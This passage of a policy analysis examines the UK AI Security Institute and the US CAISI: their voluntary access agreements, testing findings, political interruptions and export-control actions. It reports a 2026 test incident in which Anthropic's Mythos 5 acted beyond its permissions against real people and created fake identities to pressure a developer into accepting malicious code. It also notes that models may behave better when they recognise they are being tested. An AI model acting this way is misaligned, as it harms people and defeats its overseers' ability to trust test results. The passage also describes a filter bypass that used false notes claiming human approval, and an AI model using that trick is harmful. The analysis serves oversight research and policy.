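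The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. One of the dissenters' objections was that Facebook's penalty also bought it a release from claims over earlier breaches of the 2012 order, including any the FTC had not yet discovered. Such a settlement ends a dispute sooner than a trial would, but it also removes much of the reason to find out what else went wrong.

In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had also broken the newer order, and proposed to bar it from profiting from data about users under 18. Meta denied the allegations and challenged the FTC's authority in court. A $5 billion fine had not ended the disputes over compliance. The assessor's findings mattered more this time because the FTC used them as evidence for further action.

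### Legal protection for sharing warnings

Companies that discover a cyberattack can help others by sharing technical details, such as the internet address it came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. But they may fear that customers will sue them for sharing their data, that competition authorities will object to rivals exchanging information, or that a regulator will use their warnings against them. Congress tried to remove these fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

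Sharing under the Act is voluntary. A company that follows its rules gets several protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the information.
- Competition law does not prevent it from exchanging warnings with rivals.
- The public cannot obtain the information through freedom of information requests.
- Regulators may not use the information to punish the company for lawful activities.

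In return, the company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The protection covers the act of sharing and does not excuse a company for having had poor security.

The Department of Homeland Security opened a free automated system for these exchanges in 2016. A participant's computer sends a warning in a standard format. The system checks it for personal information, hides the sender's identity unless the sender agrees to reveal it, and passes the warning to the other participants' computers, often within minutes. Those computers can then automatically block the address or file identified in the warning.

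Few companies contributed. In mid-2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending in warnings, although many more received them. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of participants had fallen by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the number of warnings by 93 per cent. Volume fell mainly because one federal agency had stopped using the system over security concerns. The department's cyber agency also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The inspector general's 2025 report found that volume had recovered but still depended on a few contributors.

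The 2015 Act's legal protection removes one reason for companies to withhold cyber-threat warnings, but the Act does not reward them for sharing. A pilot who reports to NASA, by contrast, may escape a penalty. Preparing a useful warning takes an analyst's time and mostly benefits others, and a company that contributes nothing receives the same warnings as one that contributes every day.

The decline of the automated system does not prove that the Act failed. The inspector general's figures leave out exchanges between companies and through industry groups, which the Act also protects and where analysts can explain what a warning means. The volume of shared information is also a poor measure of its usefulness, because a million outdated internet addresses may be less useful than one telephone call about an attack in progress.

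The Act expired on 30 September 2025, when Congress failed to renew it. Congress revived it on 12 November as part of the law that ended a government shutdown, but only until the end of January 2026, and then extended it until 30 September 2026. Such short extensions weaken the Act even while it is in force, because a company lawyer deciding whether to approve a sharing agreement has to consider that the Act's protection might end within months. Comparing how much companies shared before, during and after the six-week lapse would be a good test of how much the protection matters to them, as long as it included private exchanges.

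### The board that investigated Microsoft

Companies share warnings mainly about attackers. Investigating a company's own mistakes is more sensitive, and from 2022 the US government had a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and private experts to do this. The board loosely resembled the body that investigates air crashes, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft digital key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid extra for detailed activity records, which many other customers did not have.

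Microsoft cooperated with the board's review, but in a report published in April 2024 the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In September 2023, Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained the key. It told the board in November that it had no evidence for an important part of this explanation, but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key.

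The report had consequences even though the board could not punish anyone. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Because the report was public, customers and legislators could press the company on specific issues. The federal government was also a major Microsoft customer, so the company had commercial reasons to cooperate and respond.

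The board also had conflicts of interest, because several of its private-sector members worked in the technology industry. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, stepped aside from the Microsoft review. This kept a competitor out of the investigation, but it also shows how few experts in a concentrated industry have no stake in the result.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. The dismissal covered too many unrelated committees to be good evidence of retaliation for the Microsoft report, but it interrupted the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies. The board had been created by executive action, and Congress had not acted on a proposal to establish it in law and let it demand evidence. Its members therefore had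 no legal protection against dismissal during an investigation, although a company that shared technical warnings with the same department was protected from lawsuits.

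## The record of the UK AI Security Institute's access agreements

UK AISI also cannot demand evidence. No British law obliges an AI developer to show it a model, so it relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does have expertise. On its website, it reports having more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

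### The promises of 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, several governments and ten companies accepted that governments had a role in testing models before and after release. Sunak presented this as a landmark agreement to test new models before their release, but it had no legal force and set no dates. Under the June wording, a company could give "priority" access after a launch and still claim to have kept its promise.

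The two sides soon disagreed about what the companies had promised. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that developers wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The government replied that testing was under way and that it expected developers to deal with any risks before launch. Google DeepMind said the institute had access to some of its most capable models.

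In April 2024 *Politico* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their latest models before release, and that Google DeepMind had given it only partial access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Politico* that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg of Meta said companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

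Clark's objection was practical. Testers need a secure connection to an unreleased model and time in a launch schedule that keeps changing. Anthropic and the institute overcame these problems within months, and in June 2024 Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Clegg doubted that Britain should be testing Meta's models separately at all, and better methods could not have resolved that objection.

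By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, according to *Time*, at least three of them before launch. Pre-release access failed once in March 2025, 18 months before the White House interrupted it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that month and later told *Time* that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its safety promises.

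### What the memoranda contain

In 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies. Such a memorandum is a written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate and is usually not legally binding.

| Company | Date | Work with the institute | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Continued research on AI capabilities and security risks | Using Claude in public services |
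| OpenAI | July 2025 | A programme for sharing technical information | Public services and possible investment in data centres |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Joint safety research, with shared models, data and ideas | An automated laboratory and AI tools for British scientists |

The government described the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and not legally binding, and no British statute would let it enforce the one with Google DeepMind either. None of the memoranda sets a deadline before launch for giving the institute a model, so a company that supplied one the day before release, or a month after it, would not clearly be breaking its memorandum.

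The memoranda also do not specify who decides what the public is told. The more detailed terms that govern testing are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may delay or veto a report. The institute's *Approach to Evaluations*, published in 2024, commits it to giving developers feedback but leaves them to decide whether to release their models. It also states that the institute does not certify any model as safe.

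Each memorandum combines safety research with commercial plans, so a government that wants a company's investment is also responsible for the body that tests that company's models. The American bank study is a reason to worry about this, because state examiners seem to have been lenient mainly out of concern for the local economy. There is no public evidence that ministers have told UK AISI to be lenient with any company, but the institute has no legal independence that would stop them from doing so.

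### What testing has found

The institute's early reports protected developers from embarrassment. In May 2024 it published results for five publicly available models, identified only by colour names such as Red and Purple. It found that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Customers could learn that safeguards were generally weak, but not which company's were weakest.

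Two joint reports with the American institute later that year did name the models. The institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release to see how much help the models could give with biology, cyberattacks and software development. They found that publicly available jailbreaks usually defeated the version of Claude's safeguards they tested. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the report on it came out on 19 November. The o1 report came out 13 days after that model's release. The developers had the results in time to act on them, but the public saw them only after the models were in use.

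In December 2025 the institute reported that it had tested more than 30 models and had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it attacked. Jailbreaks were getting harder to find, however. For dangerous biological questions, the institute's experts needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. According to the department's annual report for 2025–26, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the institute's pre-deployment tests found dozens of vulnerabilities.

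These figures come from the institute and its parent department, but developers have confirmed some of the work behind them. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI fixed some through engineering changes and used others to retrain the filters that block dangerous answers.

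In the same month, Anthropic gave a clearer example of a finding that changed a safeguard. Testers from UK AISI and its American counterpart had attacked successive versions of the filters the company was building for its Claude models. They got past an early version by inserting false notes saying that a human had already approved the request. They also found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic could not fix by blocking one phrase, so it restructured the safeguard to remove the whole class of weakness.

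Both companies benefit from looking open to scrutiny, so they had a reason to publicise this work. They also had to admit that their defences had failed, which makes the accounts more credible. But neither account describes a developer delaying or cancelling a launch because of what the institute found. Repairing a filter costs a company much less than missing a launch date, so it is not known how developers would respond to a finding they could not fix in time.

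### An incident that embarrassed both sides

In summer 2026 the institute tested the hacking skills of several models by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from and goes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the team reviewed 122 runs of the test and found that in ten of them a model had acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

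Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In one of these, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. The code was not accepted, and the institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute admitted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It no longer gives models internet access as standard. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they realised they were being tested. If the second explanation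 is right, the models' good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

The institute published its first report on 4 August, a week after noticing the problem, and named both models, even though the finding embarrassed the institute itself. The FAA inspector who let Southwest keep flying uninspected aircraft had wanted to spare his agency that kind of embarrassment. The institute may have had little choice, because the people the models had targeted could have gone public first. Still, an overseer that had become deferential could have described the incident without naming the companies, as the institute had done with its results in 2024.

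### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The US government had been tightening its control over access to advanced models for months. It had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models for part of the summer. CNBC then reported, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The interruption to British testing followed in stages:

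- In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to American organisations only. It did not submit the model to UK AISI, which it had never bypassed before, as Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra model, released the same week.
- On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.
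- On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report the next day.
- On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that the companies could again share models with the institute before release.

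The 17 days are the time between those last two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap before the reversal was at least five weeks.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official told *Politico* the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". This aim is reasonable for a model that is good at finding security flaws, because an ally that tests the model also learns which flaws it can find, and the United States would want to repair its own systems first. But UK AISI had tested Astra only weeks earlier, and OpenAI rated that model's cyber capability as "critical". Either US agencies had already finished with Astra or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

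The evidence suggests that Anthropic was not retaliating when it first bypassed the institute, even though it did so about a month after the institute published its report on Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give partners in other countries access as quickly as possible, the White House made the same request to OpenAI, and in October Anthropic published its own account of the incident alongside the institute's. But when a government asks a company to withhold a model, outsiders can no longer learn much from the company's refusal. A developer that wanted to avoid an awkward test could cite the request without harming its reputation.

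The White House had not signed any of the British memoranda, so it broke no promise by interrupting them. British officials could do everything the companies wanted and still lose access because of a decision in Washington. Scholz's model implies that a developer that expects Washington to keep interfering has less to gain from investing in its relationship with UK AISI, even if both sides have behaved well.

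*The Telegraph* credited the return of the institute's access to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. A deal that one minister won by lobbying could also end if either government changes its mind.

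### How the institute does on the six tests

UK AISI's record is strongest on adverse findings. It has broken the safeguards of every system it has seriously attacked, and it has published unwelcome conclusions about named models. An institute that softened its results to keep its access would be unlikely to have this record. It could still be softening some results, since nobody outside the institute has checked a sample of its unpublished tests by repeating them.

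The institute designs its own tests, but the developer chooses which unreleased model to supply and when. Pre-deployment testing also follows the developer's launch schedule, so if a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it, or never releases it, the institute sees it during that time only if the company offers access.

Publication has improved since 2024, when the institute referred to models by colour names, but it still reports many of its results as totals or trends. Ministers also have some influence over what is published. The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about the risks of AI in November 2026, and the institute published the letter because he asked it to. Former staff can be blunter about companies. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told *The Guardian* in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country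 from stealing their models.

The institute's findings have led mainly to repairs, which is more than the SEC achieved with Bear Stearns. Huawei is a more worrying comparison, because it repaired the faults that inspectors reported without improving its software overall. Experts now need longer to break some AI models, which suggests that developers have learned more than how to fix the reported faults, though other safety work may explain much of the improvement.

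The institute's second source of information is weaker than it looks. Anyone can test a model after release, but before release the second opinion comes from American government testers, and events in the autumn showed that the American government can cut off the British testers. Having two examiners therefore provides less protection, especially when they disagree.

The institute is weakest at escalating disputes. It can complain to the company, publish what it knows or appeal to ministers, who can then lobby, but it cannot fine a developer, order a delay or require a second test. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, while the Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A government that wants access in future has good reason to respond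 politely to a refusal.

### Goodwill or a right of access

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to what the companies have shown the institute. OpenAI gave the institute's testers access to unreleased versions of its safeguards, versions of its models without the usual refusals, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous requests. An official drafting a statute in 2023 would not have known to ask for that reasoning, because OpenAI had not yet built the monitor. The institute also worked quickly, testing more than 30 models in about two years, while Parliament passed no law on frontier AI.

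The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2024 that an evaluator relying on voluntary access has to work on terms that suit the companies, and called for a legal right of access and a power to block unsafe products. On this view, an institute that needs companies' permission cannot regulate them. The government said when it founded UK AISI in 2023 that the institute would not be a regulator, so the criticism applies mainly to ministers, who have not given any other British body the job of stopping a dangerous model.

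The two sides disagree most about whether developers would cooperate as willingly if the institute had legal powers. If developers responded by handing over only what the law specified, the institute might learn less than it does now. Experience in other industries gives some reason to doubt that it would. Nuclear peer review and pilots' confidential reporting both work alongside a regulator with legal powers, and the plants in Short and Toffel's study kept their promises better under heavy surveillance. However, those arrangements had years to become established, and a British law would apply to companies that could launch their products in other countries first.

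A law would also have had limited effect in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a law making testing a condition of sale in Britain would not have covered it. Such a law could have covered Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but if the US government had insisted that UK AISI wait, the companies would have had to delay their British launch or disobey one of the two governments. Legal powers would therefore help more with a reluctant company than with a reluctant home government. The EU will be a useful comparison because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse.

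Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help private British firms that test AI systems become trusted suppliers, partly by developing Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard. The institute would also advise the government on what to require when buying such testing for critical services, and do more research on how to verify claims about AI. This would make the institute useful even when developers deny it access, but it would not show the government whether an unreleased model is dangerous. They acknowledge that the private-market work would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

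### Ministers put an international agreement first

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Binding agreements would address a company's refusal to give access, and independence would let the institute resist a minister who wanted it to go easy on an investor. The government then postponed the bill several times, and *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration.

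Pressure in Parliament for AI legislation grew in autumn 2026. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also put forward a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that goes much further than giving the institute a right to test models. It would make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to track and limit work that might lead to it.

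On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) stated that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

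The letter is evidence against simple deference to AI companies, because a body that depends on them for access told the prime minister that their methods might not be good enough. But this criticism was safer than an adverse finding about a single product, because the passages Burnham read to Parliament concern the whole industry. He also said people in the leading companies had told him that intervention was needed.

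Burnham published the letter on 30 November. It set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and use of AI for good. He told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about its safety work, and asked if the companies would accept such principles. Burnham replied by describing his conversations with them.

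Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on the principles. He indicated that this should come before a British AI bill, according to *Business Quarter*. That order has some merit, because rules that the United States accepted would reduce the risk of another interruption. But a G20 agreement needs the consent of the US government, which has mostly favoured letting American developers police themselves. Burnham also acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

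In the meantime the government has chosen funding and cyber security law. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It also describes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan had planned to give a speech in October announcing amendments to the bill and warning that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The amendments would tighten reporting duties for operators of critical infrastructure, who mostly use AI models rather than develop them. Burnham asked the developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they remain free to decline.

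## The record of the US AI testing centre and its agreements

To an AI developer, CAISI looks much like UK AISI, with strong technical staff and no power to compel anyone. But the US government has used much more force than the British government. In June 2026 the US administration made Anthropic withdraw two models, and CAISI had little part in the decision. That month, White House officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

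### The first agreements

The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Developers had promised the White House in 2023 that they would cooperate on safety, and the agreements set specific terms for part of that promise. Each company would let the institute see major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

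The institute's first joint tests with UK AISI, in late 2024, exposed weak safeguards in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but most of the results concerned what the models could do. The American testers gave OpenAI's o1 a set of 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 per cent of them, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. They also tested how well Claude could improve other AI models, and it averaged 57 per cent on a scale where 100 per cent was the best human result. Such scores are useful to a government, but they are weak evidence of an overseer's independence, because a developer may be pleased when officials confirm that its model is unusually capable.

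### A new name and new duties

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its work on the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. It also became the industry's main contact in government and took on the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which makes it an advocate for the companies it tests. Congress removed a similar duty, to promote aviation, from the FAA in 1996.

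CAISI still found faults in American products. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of that computer about half the time. The finding was useful but easy for OpenAI to act on, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

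That month CAISI also published a much harsher report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them and could not lose access by criticising it. American politicians already distrusted Chinese AI, much as British politicians had distrusted Huawei. The report is therefore weak evidence of how bluntly CAISI would write about an American developer.

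### More developers and more than 40 evaluations

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. The agreements also supported testing in classified facilities, with evaluators from other parts of government.

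This was deeper access than most outside evaluators get, and CAISI obtained it without a statute. But the announcement did not give the number of evaluations that had found serious problems or led a developer to change anything, and CAISI had published reports on only a few of them. NIST also announced that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the administration's directives, but it did not describe the changes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

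### Two directors leave

The centre had already lost one director that April, when the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after his appointment. Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

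Burns had a conflict of interest, since he would have been responsible for testing the models of Anthropic, his former employer, and those of its rivals. But officials could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, and his career was no secret when they hired him.

His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask about both departures. The letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place but elsewhere cites reports that the White House had forced him out, so the circumstances remain unclear (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and in November CAISI still had no permanent head.

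A director whom the White House can dismiss within days has to weigh each harsh finding against the risk of displeasing the White House. An evaluator faces a similar risk when a developer controls its access. Nobody has shown that Fall or Raman softened a finding for this reason, but the incentive exists whether or not any developer has applied pressure.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, and CAISI would continue to test models and share results with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

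The instruction came as concern grew that people might use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason for some secrecy, because attackers who read that a model can break into a certain kind of system also learn which model to use and what to try.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted the security concern but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he argued that open findings help outside researchers build on the government's work and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Publication also lets customers and legislators press a developer to act, as it did in Microsoft's case.

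In late July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive operations. Yet according to Khanna's letter, CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration had told it to study this in its AI plan. Secrecy does not explain this well, because an agency trying to keep dangerous information from attackers would be expected to withhold findings about hacking and publish those about propaganda.

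The pattern may have an innocent explanation. The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and could describe the danger without explaining how to exploit it, and Britain may have wanted to publish. But the pattern is also consistent with a government releasing findings when they suit its policy. Outsiders cannot tell which is true because the officials who imposed the pause have not published any rule for what CAISI may release.

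### The June executive order

Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as strengthening cyber security, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI.

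The order told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development was covered;
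- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days for review instead of 30. Industry representatives objected that a longer review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

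CAISI had been doing this kind of testing for nearly two years, but the order does not mention it. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber security agency would lead the work, and the Commerce Department would only be consulted, through NIST. Some officials told *The Wall Street Journal* that the order gave a new group a job that CAISI was already doing. The choice was defensible because the NSA knows far more about hacking than a small standards office does, but it moved the work from an office that had published some of its results to an agency that works mostly in secret.

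The Congressional Research Service says the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The threshold depends on hacking ability alone, so a model that is dangerous only in other ways would not be covered.

### How export controls took two models off the market

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department showed that it could still remove a model from the market. It used export controls, which are laws against sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a newly released public version with stronger safeguards.

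Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, then restored them on 1 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the ban as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's capabilities in a way that threatened national security, which raised concern in the White House about Chinese access. An unnamed official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said it had received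 no detailed written support for the government's position.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that many advocates of AI safety, including Anthropic, had long wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. But it calls the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the launch, without a formal test or an agreed threshold, against a company they were already in dispute with.

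A proper evaluation could have helped settle the argument. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and someone briefed Fall on its technical capabilities, but Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. Cabinet members, presidential advisers and business leaders competed to shape the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls, and that Amazon had taken its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Because of the publication pause, the public could not compare the decision with what the government's testers had found.

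The episode also changed developers' incentives to report faults. Suppose officials withdraw a model half the time when they learn of a serious weakness, no matter who tells them. A developer that reports a weakness then has a 50 per cent chance of temporarily losing its product. If it keeps quiet, and outsiders have a 40 per cent chance of discovering the weakness, the risk falls to 20 per cent. Reporting is safer only if developers know that officials withdraw fewer than one in five models when the developer reports the weakness, and the administration has published no such policy.

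### A request that was hard to refuse

OpenAI was the next to launch a major model. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to do this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default (RANE, 2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

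No order forced OpenAI to wait. But two weeks earlier Anthropic had reportedly refused a similar request and then lost its newest products, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would harm its business. Its agreement may still have been partly sincere, since OpenAI also described the limited launch as the best way to work with the government towards wider access.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticises Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion about the executive order in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.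 Its main objection is that no rule stops officials from using this power to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one.

Defenders of the order can reply that a voluntary scheme needs some power behind it. Earlier cases support them, since pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA can punish them, and the NRC can step in if nuclear peer review fails. But those regulators work under published rules, and a pilot knows in advance what a report will excuse. In Scholz's model, a penalty encourages cooperation only to the extent that it depends on the firm's conduct. A developer that cannot tell what will provoke the government has little reason to change its safety work, though it has strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials in charge.

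It is also doubtful that the administration could turn its informal control into an open requirement. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that mandatory clearance would need either an existing statutory power, which the June order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. Keeping the scheme voluntary therefore helps the government legally as well as politically, because a request that a company has accepted is much harder to challenge in court than an order.

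### The unpublished framework

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early August a White House official said the framework was complete and had met its deadline. The White House did not publish it. By mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question already mattered in September, when the administration asked developers not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them.

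There is a good case for keeping the framework's test questions secret. If developers knew the exact hacking problems, they could train a model to do badly on them while it remained dangerous. If foreign governments knew them, they could learn what the NSA worries about. These reasons don't apply to the rules about which models need testing, how long the government may take or what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold. The government could publish those rules without revealing the questions.

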